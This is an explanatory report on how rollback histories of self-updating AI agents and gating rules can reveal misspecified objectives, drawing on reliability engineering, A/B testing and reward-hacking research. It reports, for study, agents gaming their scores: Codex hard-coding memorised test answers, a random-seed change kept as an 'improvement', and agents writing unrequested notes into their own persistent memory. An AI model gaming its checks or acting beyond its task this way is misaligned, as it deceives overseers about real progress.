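# Rollback histories as evidence of misspecified objectives in self-updating AI

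## What is a rollback history, and what is a misspecified objective?

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by using tools and reacting to the results. Some agents can now rewrite their own instructions, add to their own memory, edit the program that runs them or produce data for their own retraining. A change of this kind is a self-update if the agent itself proposes or makes it. A procedure called the gate then decides whether to keep the change, usually by comparing scores on a set of test tasks before and after. The rollback history is the full record of the changes the gate kept, those it refused and those somebody later undid, along with the scores and reasons for each.

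Engineers keep such records mainly so they can restore a version that worked. The records may also hold evidence on whether the system has been improving towards the right goal, since a gate compares only the scores its designers chose.

### A loop that edits its own scaffold

The Chinese AI company MiniMax (2026) described a working example in March, when it released its language model M2.7. The company had asked M2.7 to improve a model's programming performance by editing that model's scaffold, the code, prompts and tools around a model that turn it into an agent (often called a harness). In each round, M2.7 analysed failed attempts, planned a change, edited the scaffold, ran the evaluations, compared the results, and kept or reverted the edit. It completed more than 100 rounds on its own. The useful edits included better combinations of sampling settings (which control how varied a model's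 output is), a guideline to look for the same bug in other files after fixing it in one, and a check for agents stuck in a loop. MiniMax reported a 30% improvement on its internal evaluation sets.

*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), the company's technical report, describes researchers configuring the goals and reviewing major decisions, while the model continues working between reviews. It is less clear that people control the scoring, because MiniMax says its harness also builds evaluation sets for internal tasks by itself. The announcement does not give the number of kept and reverted edits, or specify whether M2.7 chose its edits using the same sets that showed the 30% gain. If it did, part of the gain may come from a scaffold that fits those particular tasks. Checking this would require the round-by-round record.

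Loops like this are no longer rare. Fortune (2026) reported on the "Karpathy Loop", an analyst's name for a setup by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which an agent may edit one file to improve one metric, with a fixed time limit for each experiment. Karpathy's agent improves a separate training program rather than itself, but the rule for keeping changes is much the same. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys papers on AI systems that take part in their own improvement. The number of papers in its main sample rose from fewer than ten per quarter in early 2024 to roughly 500 in the second quarter of 2026.

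### What a system can change, and how to change it back

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and a scaffold of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. It describes changes to the scaffold as faster and easier to reverse than changes to the weights. But some parts of the scaffold are easier to restore than others.

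Prompts, tool definitions and control code are files, so version control, the software programmers use to store successive states of their files, can restore any earlier state exactly. The edits are often small. In *Self-Harness* (2026), the edits that were kept for an agent built on MiniMax M2.5 included an instruction to create output early and a redirection after 50 tool calls, and the agent's pass rate rose from 42.2% to 53.9%.

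Memory is harder to roll back, because an agent adds to it while working, often in a place that version control does not cover. Restoring last month's memory also discards anything useful the agent has stored since. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) twice found that an agent had saved unrequested notes for "future runs" in its own long-lived memory, where resetting the code would not have removed them.

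Weights are the hardest to roll back. Training changes many of them at once, so engineers cannot simply remove one update and keep the later ones. They can restore a saved copy if they kept one. The loop in *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) saved its fitted models outside version control and overwrote them on every run. Rerunning the old script rebuilds the old model there, but rerunning training for a large language model would take far more compute.

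A rollback restores an earlier version, whatever the reason. It can follow a rejection, in which the gate refuses a proposed change before it goes into use, or a reversal, in which a person or an automatic rule undoes a change that was already in use. Many logs use "revert" for both. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes an agent that ran about a hundred experiments on the design of an image-recognition network. The agent edited the code, tested the result, and reverted whatever failed to beat the best version so far, while the log kept an entry for each attempt. Those reverts are rejections, since nothing had come to depend on the edits, and the same seems true of M2.7's reverts.

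A rejection normally rests only on the gate's score. A reversal comes after the change has been in use, even if only in a canary (a trial release to a small share of traffic). By then, complaints, breakdowns or a separate test may have supplied an outside measure, meaning evidence about the change that played no part in the gate's decision.

### When the score and the goal come apart

The score that the gate uses is the measured objective. It stands in for the intended objective, which is what the designers want, whether or not anyone can measure it. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) gives the gate's task a formal shape. Write A for the current agent and A + c for the same agent with change c. The gate has results from a validation set, a limited collection of test tasks. Reliable adoption requires that

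J(A + c) > J(A),

where J is the expected reward over the tasks that users bring. A gate can get this wrong because its sample of tasks was small or unlucky, and more testing helps with that. It can also get everything right by this formula and still do harm, because the reward inside J leaves out something that the designers care about. More tests of the same kind do nothing for that problem.

A measured objective that can rise while the intended objective falls is a misspecified objective. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made the idea exact. Two objectives J₁ and J₂ form a "hackable" pair if there are two policies (ways of behaving) π and π′ such that

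J₁(π) < J₁(π′) while J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Their example is a robot whose owner wants the attic, bedroom and kitchen clean and values them equally. If the score counts only the attic, the robot gains a point by cleaning only the attic instead of the bedroom and kitchen, and the owner goes from two clean rooms to one. If the score counts the attic and the bedroom, the robot can neglect the kitchen without losing points, but no change that raises its score leaves the owner worse off overall.

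*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines misspecification more broadly, as any failure of the score to preserve the designers' order of preference, which would include the neglected kitchen. For a gate that keeps only changes that raise the score, the narrower definition identifies the dangerous case. That case is also very common. Skalse and colleagues proved that if every possible policy is allowed, including randomised ones, only trivial pairs of objectives avoid it, such as those in which one score never varies. Less trivial safe pairs can exist when the policies are restricted to a finite set. Almost any measured objective is therefore misspecified in principle, and the practical question is whether a given system's updates have taken it to a point where the two objectives diverge.

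Hospital targets show that the same thing happens without AI. From 2001 the English health service rated its hospital trusts on a few key targets, and chief executives of failing trusts risked their jobs. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, describe how eye services in Bristol met the target for new patients' waiting times by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. By one estimate, at least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result. The targets also did some good, as the share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004. But Bevan and Hood point out that when reported figures meet a target, neither the government nor the public can tell whether all is well, unmeasured care has suffered, staff have met the letter of the target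 but defeated its purpose, or someone has obscured or invented the figures.

### An invented history

The history below belongs to an imaginary coding agent whose gate keeps a change if the agent then solves more of the 200 test tasks than before.

| No. | Change | Score before and after | Decision | Later fate | Recorded reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt: create the output file early | 61.0% → 64.5% | Kept | In use | Fewer tasks end without a file |
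| 2 | Tool: search returns whole files | 64.5% → 63.0% | Rejected | Never in use | Score fell |
| 3 | Code: change approach after 50 tool calls | 64.5% → 67.0% | Kept | Reversed the next day | Score back at 64.0% on a rerun |
| 4 | Memory: store past fixes and reuse them | 64.5% → 69.0% | Kept | Reversed after change 6 | Customers found code from other projects in theirs |
| 5 | Prompt: finish once the visible tests pass | 69.0% → 72.5% | Kept | In use | Fewer tasks run out of time |
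| 6 | Weights: train on the agent's own solved tasks | 72.5% → 75.0% | Kept | In use | Score rose |

The agent's test score rose from 61% to 75% in six steps. Engineers reversed change 3 because its gain disappeared on a second run, which suggests that the first measurement was lucky but has no bearing on whether the goal is right. Change 4 is more useful for judging the goal because the customers' complaints are an outside measure. They suggest that the test tasks reward a kind of copying that customers do not want. But nobody reran the 200 tasks when the complaints came in, so we can't tell from the record whether the 4.5-point gain was real.

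Change 5 could be harmless or the worst of the changes. An agent that finishes once the visible tests pass saves time, but it may also stop checking anything those tests don't cover. The entry would look the same in either case because there is no outside measure for this change.

The history also has no score for the agent that is now running, because the gate scored changes 5 and 6 while the stored fixes were still in place, before change 4 was reversed. Real histories have similar gaps. *Self-Evolving Agentic Workflows via Semantic Decomposition of Complex Tasks* (2026) matches 166 rating records to 159 revisions of game-playing agents, but warns that the match does not establish which edit caused a change in rating. The recorded reasons also need care. The log in *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows* includes every attempt, even those that crashed, but the agent assigns the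 verdicts, so they are its own account of its work.

A troubling history can look ordinary, as logs published by Askarbekuly and colleagues show. They had two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, write a program that identifies which Quran verses a person has recited from an error-prone transcript. Each row of the log recorded the time, the code version, the parts of the score and the decision to keep or discard. The agents kept similar shares of their edits, 59 of 68 across Codex's three runs and 30 of 38 across Claude Code's three, and Codex ended with error scores about ten times lower. But Codex's final programs each contained between 19 and 41 hard-coded verse numbers, largely memorised answers to individual test recordings, while Claude Code's contained none. The researchers found this by counting the hard-coded numbers in the finished code, a measure that the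 gate never used.

### Two questions about the record

Can a history of this kind expose a wrong objective when that same objective decided most of what is in it? Such a history can also miss residual effects, which are effects of a change that outlast its rollback. In the invented example, change 6 trained the weights on tasks that the agent had solved using the stored fixes. The record lists change 4 as undone, but deleting the fixes does not remove what the weights learned from them. The Bristol eye clinics had a residual effect too, since reinstating the follow-up appointments would have protected later patients but would not have restored the sight that others had lost.

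Most research on whether a rollback history can expose a misspecified objective covers only part of the question, under other names. Work on reward hacking and specification gaming examines how agents exploit a flawed score, usually by looking at their behaviour or finished products rather than at the sequence of kept and undone changes. Reliability engineers know a great deal about undoing changes to live systems, but mainly to keep those systems running. The idea of a program that undoes its own modifications is older than language models. Ren and colleagues trace it to Jürgen Schmidhuber's "success-story algorithm" of the 1990s, which backtracked through a system's changes to its own policy to secure lasting increases in the rate of reward. The algorithm used reward to judge those changes, so it relied on the reward being correct.

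Recent surveys come closer to describing the record itself. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) separates what an agent updates from how it proposes and admits changes, which is roughly the division between the entries in a history and the gate. Chen and colleagues sort 1,250 papers by what the system improves and by who validates the improvement. They acknowledge that neither axis captures whether the criterion in use is still the right one.

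## What have reliability engineers learned from changes that break live systems?

Companies that run large online services kept rollback histories long before AI agents began to edit themselves. Their engineers know roughly how often changes cause outages, and they have automated much of the work of catching and undoing bad changes.

### How many outages come from changes?

Google has software engineers rather than system administrators keep its services running, and calls this site reliability engineering. The *Introduction* to its 2016 book on the subject attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes in a live system. *Learning from Change* (Kapel, Lennartz and colleagues, 2026), a study of the Dutch bank ING, still cites that estimate. But Google doesn't give the sample, the period or the definition of an outage behind it. The chapter also uses "change" loosely. In another passage, it counts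 a new type of user traffic as a change, which engineers can't roll back.

Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis*, an appendix to the later *Site Reliability Workbook*, breaks outages down by trigger, the event that set the incident off. Engineers record the trigger in Google's template for postmortems, the reports they write after significant incidents. In a sample of thousands of postmortems from 2010 to 2017, 37% of outages began with a binary push (the release of a new build of a program) and 31% with a configuration push (a change to its settings). The total of 68% is close to the older estimate and may come from some of the same postmortems. Changes in user behaviour triggered 9% of outages, and hardware only 2%. The eight listed triggers add up to 100%, so the percentages may leave out outages with rarer triggers.

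The appendix lists root causes separately, with software at 41%, failures in the development process at 20% and complex system behaviour at 17%. The distinction matters when reading a rollback history because a release can set off an outage by exposing an existing fault. Undoing the release then ends the outage but leaves the fault in place.

Newer figures are mostly lower. *Identifying Bad Software Changes via Multimodal Anomaly Detection for Online Service Systems* (2021) attributes about 50.4% of incidents at a large commercial bank to bad changes. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 study of severe incidents at a large cloud service, where code bugs caused 27.0%, deployment problems 13.2% and configuration bugs 12.5%. Changes therefore caused 52.7% if every code bug counts as a change, though some of the bugs may have been in the code for years. *Incidents*, an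 engineer's undated analysis of outages at one company, found that changes triggered about a third of the impact, even though it counts product experiments as changes.

Each organisation sorts its incidents in its own way, so these figures don't refute Google's, but they do suggest that 70% is towards the high end. Changes cause a large share of outages partly because there are so many of them, so Google's estimate doesn't mean that changes are usually dangerous. Kapel and colleagues examined 175,000 changes that ING made in the year to October 2023 and could link only about 2.4% of them to a serious incident.

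### How much failure is acceptable?

Changes cause outages, so the people who keep a service running have a reason to resist them, and the people who build new features have a reason to get around that resistance. Google describes how operations teams used to add launch reviews that checked for every problem that had ever caused an outage. Developers responded by having fewer "launches" and more "flag flips" and "incremental updates", which did not need a review. They had found a gap between what the reviews checked and what they were meant to prevent, much as the Bristol eye clinics had.

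Google limits the risk from releases with an agreed error budget. A service level objective is a target for some measure of the service, such as the share of requests that succeed, and the error budget is one minus that target. A 99.99% target leaves a budget of 0.01%, or about four minutes of complete outage in 30 days. Developers may use up the budget on risky launches, but once it is gone, releases can stop for the rest of the quarter.

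Perfect reliability is rarely the right target, because users can't tell 100% from 99.999%. Google treats the choice of target as a product question rather than a technical one, so the business considers what level of availability will satisfy users, what alternatives they have and how their usage changes with availability. Reliability engineers then work to that target.

### How a canary works

Pre-release tests miss some faults because no test environment exactly matches a live service. *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* (Walcer, Guliani and colleagues) describes a change to YouTube's caching settings that Google pushed everywhere at once. The engineers were fairly sure it was harmless, but it crippled the service for 13 minutes. Releasing the change to a few users first, a practice called canarying, might have confined the damage to them. Google's *Canarying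 Releases* explains how to do this.

Engineers first choose a small share of the machines, users or traffic, called the canary, to receive the new version. The rest, the control, stays on the old one. The canary should be small enough to limit the damage and large enough to represent the whole service. In Google's example, a release fails on 20% of requests, but the canary takes only 5% of the traffic, so the overall error rate is 1%. That protects users but makes the fault hard to spot in overall figures, so engineers have to record results separately for each version.

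Engineers then choose what to measure. Google recommends perhaps a dozen metrics at most, ranked by how well they reflect problems that users would notice. Error codes and response times are good choices for a web service. Processor use is a poor one because it can rise without hurting anybody, and operators learn to ignore a canary that raises too many false alarms.

How long a canary runs depends on the release schedule as well as on statistics. A team that releases 20 times a day can't run each canary for a week, especially as Google advises against running several at once. The time of day matters too, since some faults appear only under heavy load.

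The comparison should cover the same period for both versions. Engineers who compare the service before and after a Monday release are partly comparing a weekend with a working day. Even a simultaneous comparison can mislead when the two versions share a database or a cache, because a bad canary may also slow the control down and shrink the difference between them. Google therefore recommends also checking both versions against the service level objective.

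If the canary does clearly worse than the control, engineers pause the release, roll it back or investigate. Otherwise they extend the release to a larger share and repeat the comparison. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automates these decisions for every code and configuration change entering Meta's live services. Most of Meta's release pipelines roll back automatically when a check fails, while others pause and call an engineer.

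### What a canary can miss

Suppose a canary receives 50,000 requests and the old version fails on 0.1% of requests. A harmless new version would produce about 50 errors, give or take about seven. A new version that doubles the error rate to 0.2% would produce about 100, far too many to attribute to chance.

Now suppose that the new version corrupts a customer's record once in every 100,000 requests. The expected number of cases in the canary is 0.5, and the chance of seeing none at all is

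(1 − 1/100,000)^50,000 ≈ e^(−0.5) ≈ 61%.

If a change corrupts one record per 100,000 requests, engineers would need about 300,000 requests for a 95% chance of seeing even one corrupted record. That record would be easy to overlook among 300 ordinary errors unless a metric counted corrupted records separately. After full release, a service with 100 million requests a day would corrupt about 1,000 records daily.

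A one-day canary release will not reveal a harm that takes three weeks to appear, however much traffic it receives. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) cites a study by He and colleagues of 256 incidents in four large systems, in which 37.87% of the faulty changes had made the system less able to tolerate later faults. Ordinary monitoring after a change misses this, because nothing goes wrong until another fault occurs. To catch such changes, He and colleagues deliberately caused faults in a test environment and observed how the changed system coped.

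A canary release is more likely to catch rare harms if it gets more traffic, and slow ones if it runs longer. Neither helps if no metric covers the harm, or if people discount the signs of it, as happened with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 after a favourable trial release. Change 5 in the invented history, an instruction for the agent to finish once the visible tests passed, would probably do well in a canary that measured only speed and error codes.

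### Tracing a fault to one of many releases

When several releases overlap, engineers must also work out which one caused a problem. Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, has more than 300 deployments a day, and about 45% of its clusters of machines receive more than one in a day. In *Gandalf*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2020) describe the system Microsoft built to monitor these releases and stop the bad ones.

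Gandalf first groups raw error messages into types of fault. It forecasts how often each type should occur from the previous 30 days, and flags any count more than four standard deviations from the forecast. To find the release responsible, it treats each fault on a machine as a vote for blaming every update that had recently reached that machine, and as a veto against blaming every update that arrived only afterwards. It then adds up the votes and vetoes across all machines.

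Suppose that updates X and Y go out on the same day and 40 machines crash. Every crash comes after X arrived, but on 25 of the machines Y had not arrived yet. X has 40 votes and no vetoes. Y has 15 votes and 25 vetoes, so it drops out. For an update whose votes outnumber its vetoes, the score is

S = Σ wᵢ log[(Pᵢ − B + 1) / (B + 1)],

where B is the number of vetoes and Pᵢ is the number of votes within a given time of the update's arrival. The four time windows are one hour, 24 hours, 72 hours and the whole period so far, with weights wᵢ of 8, 4, 2 and 1, because a fault soon after an update is more likely to be its doing. Gandalf also ignores an update if too few of the affected machines had the fault while that update was going out. The update with the highest score takes the blame, though scores fade with age so that old releases don't attract blame for new faults. Finally, a classifier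 trained on past cases decides whether the damage is wide enough to stop the release.

A fast version of the analysis covers the hour before and after each deployment and reaches a decision in about five minutes. A slower version takes about three hours but covers a 30-day window, so it can find delayed faults like those from a 2018 network update, which crashed machines 24 to 72 hours after it arrived.

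Li and colleagues report that over several months in 2018 Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in updates to the software that hosts customers' virtual machines. Its precision was 92.4%, so about one alarm in 13 was false. They put its recall, the share of bad releases it caught, at 100% because no bad release caused a high-impact outage. That standard leaves out any harm too mild or obscure to be reported as a serious incident. For the services that manage the platform, Gandalf raised 39 alarms, two of them false, and missed two real problems. The paper gives a recall of 99.8% for these services, but catching 37 problems and missing two gives about 95%. The higher figure is close to the share of approved releases that turned out to be sound.

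One faulty update deleted an important folder without causing any immediate trouble. When a customer's operating system update later tried to use the folder, Gandalf wrongly identified that update as the cause. Rolling it back would have recorded a reversal against the wrong change. People can also misjudge the cause. When Gandalf stopped an update to another service, the team responsible said it hadn't caused the faults and had the release unblocked. Gandalf stopped the update again at the next stage, and the team then found that it was to blame.

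Gandalf also depends on engineers to say which faults matter. They had set custom weights for 47% of fault types, and when Li and colleagues removed those weights for new faults, recall fell by 73.2%. *MagmaScope*, a newer system for finding the change that caused an emergency, has to work with incident evidence scattered across many sources.

This method may not transfer easily to a self-updating agent. The vetoes are informative because updates reach machines at different times, so some machines fail before a suspect update arrives. An agent that exists in one copy and makes each change on top of the last provides no such comparison.

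### What engineers use the record for

Engineers can use rollback records to calculate the change failure rate, the share of deployments that cause a failure in production. *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics* (Harvey, 2026) traces the rate's place in DORA, a research programme that since 2014 has studied how companies deliver software. DORA uses the rate as a measure of instability, and in 2024 it added the deployment rework rate, the share of deployments that are unplanned and made to fix bugs.

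In the invented history, engineers reversed two of the five changes the gate kept, so the change failure rate is 40% if each reversal counts as a failure. The rate doesn't distinguish the reversal that followed a lucky score from the one that followed customers' complaints. A high rate also may not be a bad sign. DORA found in its 2025 report that performance could improve while instability increased, and suggested that teams take more risks when their tools make recovery fast and easy. A self-updating system with easy rollback might have many reversals for the same reason.

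Engineers also use past incidents to find the parts of a system that tend to break. *Characterizing Post-Incident Software Evolution* (2026) examined the changes that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, made in response to incidents. These changes were concentrated in a few code repositories and were 4.6 times as likely as other changes to concern server configuration. At the bank ING, Kapel and colleagues trained models to predict which planned changes would cause an incident, and the best model outperformed the bank's existing rules. The researchers counted a change as harmful only if an incident ticket named it as the cause. *On the Difficulty of Identifying Incident-Inducing Changes*, an earlier paper by Kapel, Cruz and colleagues, showed that this link can be hard to establish.

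A rollback record is an incomplete list of bad changes, because engineers often repair a fault without undoing the change that caused it. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), rollback was the remedy in only 15.2% of incidents. The record also includes changes that were fine. Hilton (2017), in *Reliable releases and rollbacks*, says that Google teams roll back as soon as they reasonably suspect a release and investigate afterwards. He also advises teams that haven't rolled back for a few weeks to do it "just because", to check that the procedure still works, and these drills would look the same as emergency rollbacks in a record that doesn't include reasons.

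KL and colleagues describe a daily process Meta uses to evaluate its checks. It compares each check's results with what happened next, including whether engineers tried to release the same change again after a rollback. If they did and the release went well, the check had probably raised a false alarm. Over a year, this and other improvements cut the false-positive rate from 12.1% to 2.7%. A rollback history can therefore show that a measure is faulty, but only if there is independent evidence of what the correct result would have been.

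But Meta was correcting the checks and never doubted its aim of keeping its services healthy. In ordinary reliability work, engineers treat a rollback as evidence against the change and don't usually question the target that the change missed. This is reasonable when the target is for requests to succeed, since a failed request is nearly always bad for the user. The score that a self-updating agent tries to raise is usually a much less direct measure of what people want, so its target deserves as much suspicion as the change.

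### Experiments that question the target

Companies test new features on their users with controlled experiments, or A/B tests, which assign users at random to the old or the new version and compare the results. A canary is much the same thing, as Google points out, but its purpose is to find out whether a change has broken anything. A product experiment is meant to find out whether the change is an improvement, so somebody has to decide what counts as one.

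In *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments: Five Puzzling Outcomes Explained* (2012), Ron Kohavi and colleagues at Microsoft described a bug in an experiment on the Bing search engine that gave users very poor results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, because people had to search again and clicked on more advertisements. A gate that kept any change that raised those two numbers would have kept the bug. Kohavi and colleagues concluded that a search engine should aim for fewer queries per session and more sessions per user, since people come back to a service that works.

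The numbers looked absurd to the engineers because they knew the change was a bug. If someone had proposed the same change as a better way to rank pages, the engineers might have mistaken the experiment for a great success.

Guardrail metrics offer some protection against this. They are measures that an experiment isn't meant to improve but must not make worse, such as loading time, complaints or the number of people who leave. A team testing a change to increase revenue might reject it if sessions per user fell. How the team uses the guardrail matters when interpreting a rollback history. If a bad result automatically blocks the change, the guardrail is part of the gate, and a system that learns to satisfy the gate can learn to satisfy the guardrail too. The guardrail stays outside the gate if the team looks at it only after deciding on the change.

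Long-term holdouts can reveal harms that take weeks to appear. A company releases one or more changes to nearly everyone but keeps a small random group on the old version for months, then compares the two groups. *Focusing on the Long-term: It's Good for Users and Business* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes related long experiments that Google ran on search advertising. Google found that people who saw poor advertisements gradually learned to ignore advertisements in general, so a short test could overstate the value of showing more. Partly as a result, it halved the number of advertisements in its mobile search results.

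People in a holdout go without any real improvements, and the company has to keep an old version running. If the holdout covers a series of changes, it can show that they did harm together without showing which of them was responsible. Someone still has to choose what to compare after those months. A holdout that measured only queries and revenue would have made the Bing bug look like an improvement for as long as users put up with it.

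## How do self-updating systems decide what to keep and what to undo?

Self-updating systems usually use a fixed rule to decide whether to keep a change, whereas people make that decision after reviewing the results of a product experiment. The rule determines which changes appear in the history as kept, rejected or reversed, so the same kind of entry can mean different things in systems with different rules.

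### Undoing changes that don't speed up reward

Schmidhuber's success-story algorithm lets an agent change itself first and evaluates the change later. In *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997), an agent collects numerical rewards as it acts, and some of its actions alter its own policy. Before an alteration takes effect, the agent saves the old settings on a stack, a list whose newest entry is always removed first. The stack also holds tags that each record a time and the total reward collected by then.

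Every so often, the algorithm checks whether the surviving changes have paid off. Write R(t) for the total reward collected by time t, and t₁, t₂ and so on for the times of the surviving changes, oldest first. The check enforces

R(t)/t < [R(t) − R(t₁)]/(t − t₁) < [R(t) − R(t₂)]/(t − t₂) < …

The average reward per step since the oldest surviving change must exceed the lifetime average, and the average since each later change must exceed the average since the one before it. The algorithm checks the newest change first. If that change fails this test, the algorithm restores the old settings, removes the entry from the stack and checks the next newest change.

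Suppose that at time 100 an agent has collected 50 units of reward, a lifetime average of 0.5 per step. It made change A at time 40, when it had 14 units, and change B at time 80, when it had 40. It has collected 36 units in the 60 steps since A, or 0.6 per step, and 10 units in the 20 steps since B, or 0.5 per step. The algorithm undoes B because the average since B is lower than the average since A. It then keeps A because the average since A is higher than the lifetime average.

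Change B fails because the agent earned less per step after B than the 0.65 it averaged between A and B, even though it earned more than the 0.35 it averaged before A. The time the agent spends learning or testing itself also counts, so a change can fail if its gains don't make up for the time it takes.

A's average includes everything the agent collected after B as well. Schmidhuber and colleagues wanted this, because an early change may be valuable mainly for the later changes it makes possible. For example, A might improve how the agent searches for new policies but bring no extra reward by itself. The agent keeps earning 0.35 per step until time 80, when the better search finds change C, and then earns 0.9 per step. At time 100 it has 46 units, a lifetime average of 0.46. Its average is 0.53 since A and 0.9 since C, so it keeps both changes.

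The sums would be the same if A had been useless and had contributed nothing to C. The result also depends on when the check runs. A check at time 80, just before C, would have undone A, because the average since A and the lifetime average were both 0.35. Schmidhuber and colleagues acknowledge that there is no good way to choose the times in advance, since nobody knows how long a reward will take to arrive. They therefore let the agent learn when to call the check. Schmidhuber (2011) wrote in a one-page summary, *Lifelong Credit Assignment with the Success-Story Algorithm*, that the agent learns to extend its evaluations until the reward statistics are reliable.

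Each change gets only one trial, because the agent has one life and can't go back and run without the change. If the tasks happened to get easier after time 40, A would appear to have caused the improvement. Reliability engineers avoid this problem by running the changed version (the canary) alongside an unchanged control, but the success-story algorithm compares only results before and after a change.

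### Keeping whatever raises the score

Most recent systems test a change before using it and keep it if the score goes up. Yin, Liu and Qi (2026), in *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?*, call this a greedy gate. If L is the share of a fixed set of validation tasks that a version solves, a candidate θ′ replaces the current version θ when

L(θ′) > L(θ),

and otherwise the current version stays. The size of the gain makes no difference, so one extra task is enough.

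Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026), a program for automated experiments, is a very small example. It gives a coding agent a working program that trains a small language model. The agent may edit only one file, which contains the model's design and training procedure. It must not edit a second file, which prepares the data and computes the score. A third file holds the agent's instructions, which a person writes and improves.

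The agent edits the training file, commits the edit to version control and trains the model for exactly five minutes. The score is the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of validation text, so lower is better. If the score improves, the agent keeps the edit and builds on it; otherwise, it resets the file to the last good version. The agent can run about 12 experiments an hour, or roughly 100 overnight, and it leaves the user a log of them.

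The method finds real improvements. In *The Karpathy Loop*, Kahn (2026) reported for Fortune that a two-day run of 700 experiments found 20 changes that improved training. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger model, which trained 11% faster. That speedup is better evidence of improvement than the scores in the log, because the larger model was not used to choose the changes.

But the last "Kept Improvement" on the plot that Karpathy published with the program was "random seed 42 -> 137", as a reader pointed out in a Hacker News thread started by simonpure. A random seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator. In a training program it typically determines the model's initial weights, so a new seed gives a slightly different model from the same recipe, and some of those models score better by luck.

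The agent hadn't touched the scoring file, and its new model scored better on the validation text. But the training recipe was no better, and the advantage could easily disappear after the next edit or in a larger model. A later run tried seed 137 and got no benefit. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026), which describes an automated research system for robot navigation, lists changing the seed and narrowing the validation data among the known ways that loops with a single score end up gaming it.

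### The optimizer's curse

The seed is an unusually clear case of the optimizer's curse. When an agent picks the best-looking of several noisy results, the winning score tends to be too high, because selection favours lucky changes as well as good ones. Only the part of the score that came from real improvement should carry over to new tasks.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derive the size of the effect. Suppose that a gate uses 200 tasks and that an edit changes the result on a tenth of them, for better as often as for worse. The edit's true effect is zero, but the measured effect will typically be off by

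√(0.1/200) ≈ 2.2 percentage points.

If the agent tries four such edits and the errors are independent, the best will appear to gain about 2.3 points on average. The best of 16 will appear to gain about 4.0. Change 3 in the invented history appeared to gain 2.5 points, but the gain vanished on a rerun.

A harmful edit can be kept in the same way, even when there are no competing edits. Suppose an edit lowers the true success rate by two points and the typical measurement error is also two points. The edit will look like an improvement about one time in six. When it does, the history will record an average gain of about one point instead of the two-point loss.

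This matters more because most proposals are not good. Hu and Tang had small Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions for tasks such as classifying questions and solving maths problems. They scored every candidate on 600 tasks that the gate never used. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but after that only 4% to 39% of rewrites, depending on the setting, improved on the version they were meant to replace.

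In a further preregistered experiment, Hu and Tang compared the final score on the gate's own tasks with accuracy on the 600 unused tasks. The gate's score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 tasks in the gate, and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. A larger test set therefore made the recorded scores more accurate, but the agent's real gains grew with the size of the test set only on question classification, not on the maths problems.

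A version that scored well by luck can also be hard to replace, because the next candidate has to beat its inflated score. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in. Their results are consistent with it, but they didn't isolate it as a cause, and using a fresh set of tasks in each round brought no improvement in the one setting where they tried it.

If lock-in occurs, a long run of rejections could mean either that the agent has run out of good ideas or that it is producing modest improvements that can't beat a lucky score. Yin and colleagues point out that the score curve can't distinguish these cases, because a rejected proposal leaves it flat whether the proposal was nearly good enough or terrible. They instead examine how each candidate did on each task, and stop the loop when the evidence suggests that further proposals aren't worth making. On a question-answering benchmark, their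 method stopped after four of 40 rounds and returned the version from round 1, which answered 82.43% of unseen questions correctly, compared with 82.00% for the version that the full run selected.

### Counting what an edit breaks

An average score also hides regressions, which are tasks the agent could do before an edit but fails afterward. An edit that fixes nine tasks and breaks eight raises the score by one task, so a greedy gate keeps it, even though the agent is now worse for users who relied on those eight tasks. In *SAGE*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026) designed a gate that counts regressions.

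SAGE deals with agents that improve by editing a skill document, a written guide to planning, using tools and making decisions. Its gate runs the current and edited versions on the same validation tasks, then counts w, the tasks that only the edited version solves, and ℓ, the tasks that only the current version solves. It ignores tasks on which both succeed or both fail, since these don't show which version is better.

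The gate then applies a weight λ, which is at least 1, to each broken task. With λ = 2, an edit must fix more than two tasks for every one it breaks. SAGE accepts an edit only if it meets all of these conditions:

- the weighted gain w − λℓ is above zero;
- the edit breaks no more than a set share of the tasks that the current version solves;
- a one-sided paired test gives a p-value below a chosen threshold.

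The paired test considers only the m = w + ℓ tasks on which the versions differ. If λ = 1 and the edit makes no difference on balance, each of those tasks is like the toss of a fair coin. The p-value is the chance that at least w of m tosses come up heads. For general λ, the coin comes up heads with probability λ/(1 + λ):

p = Pr[Bin(m, λ/(1 + λ)) ≥ w].

An edit that fixes five tasks and breaks three, with equal weights, can be compared to eight fair coin tosses in which heads is a fix. There are 256 possible sequences of eight tosses, and 56 + 28 + 8 + 1 = 93 of them have at least five heads. The probability of getting a result at least this good by luck is therefore p = 93/256 ≈ 0.36. For an edit that fixes eight tasks and breaks none, p = 1/256 ≈ 0.004. With the usual threshold of 0.05, SAGE would reject the first edit and could accept the second.

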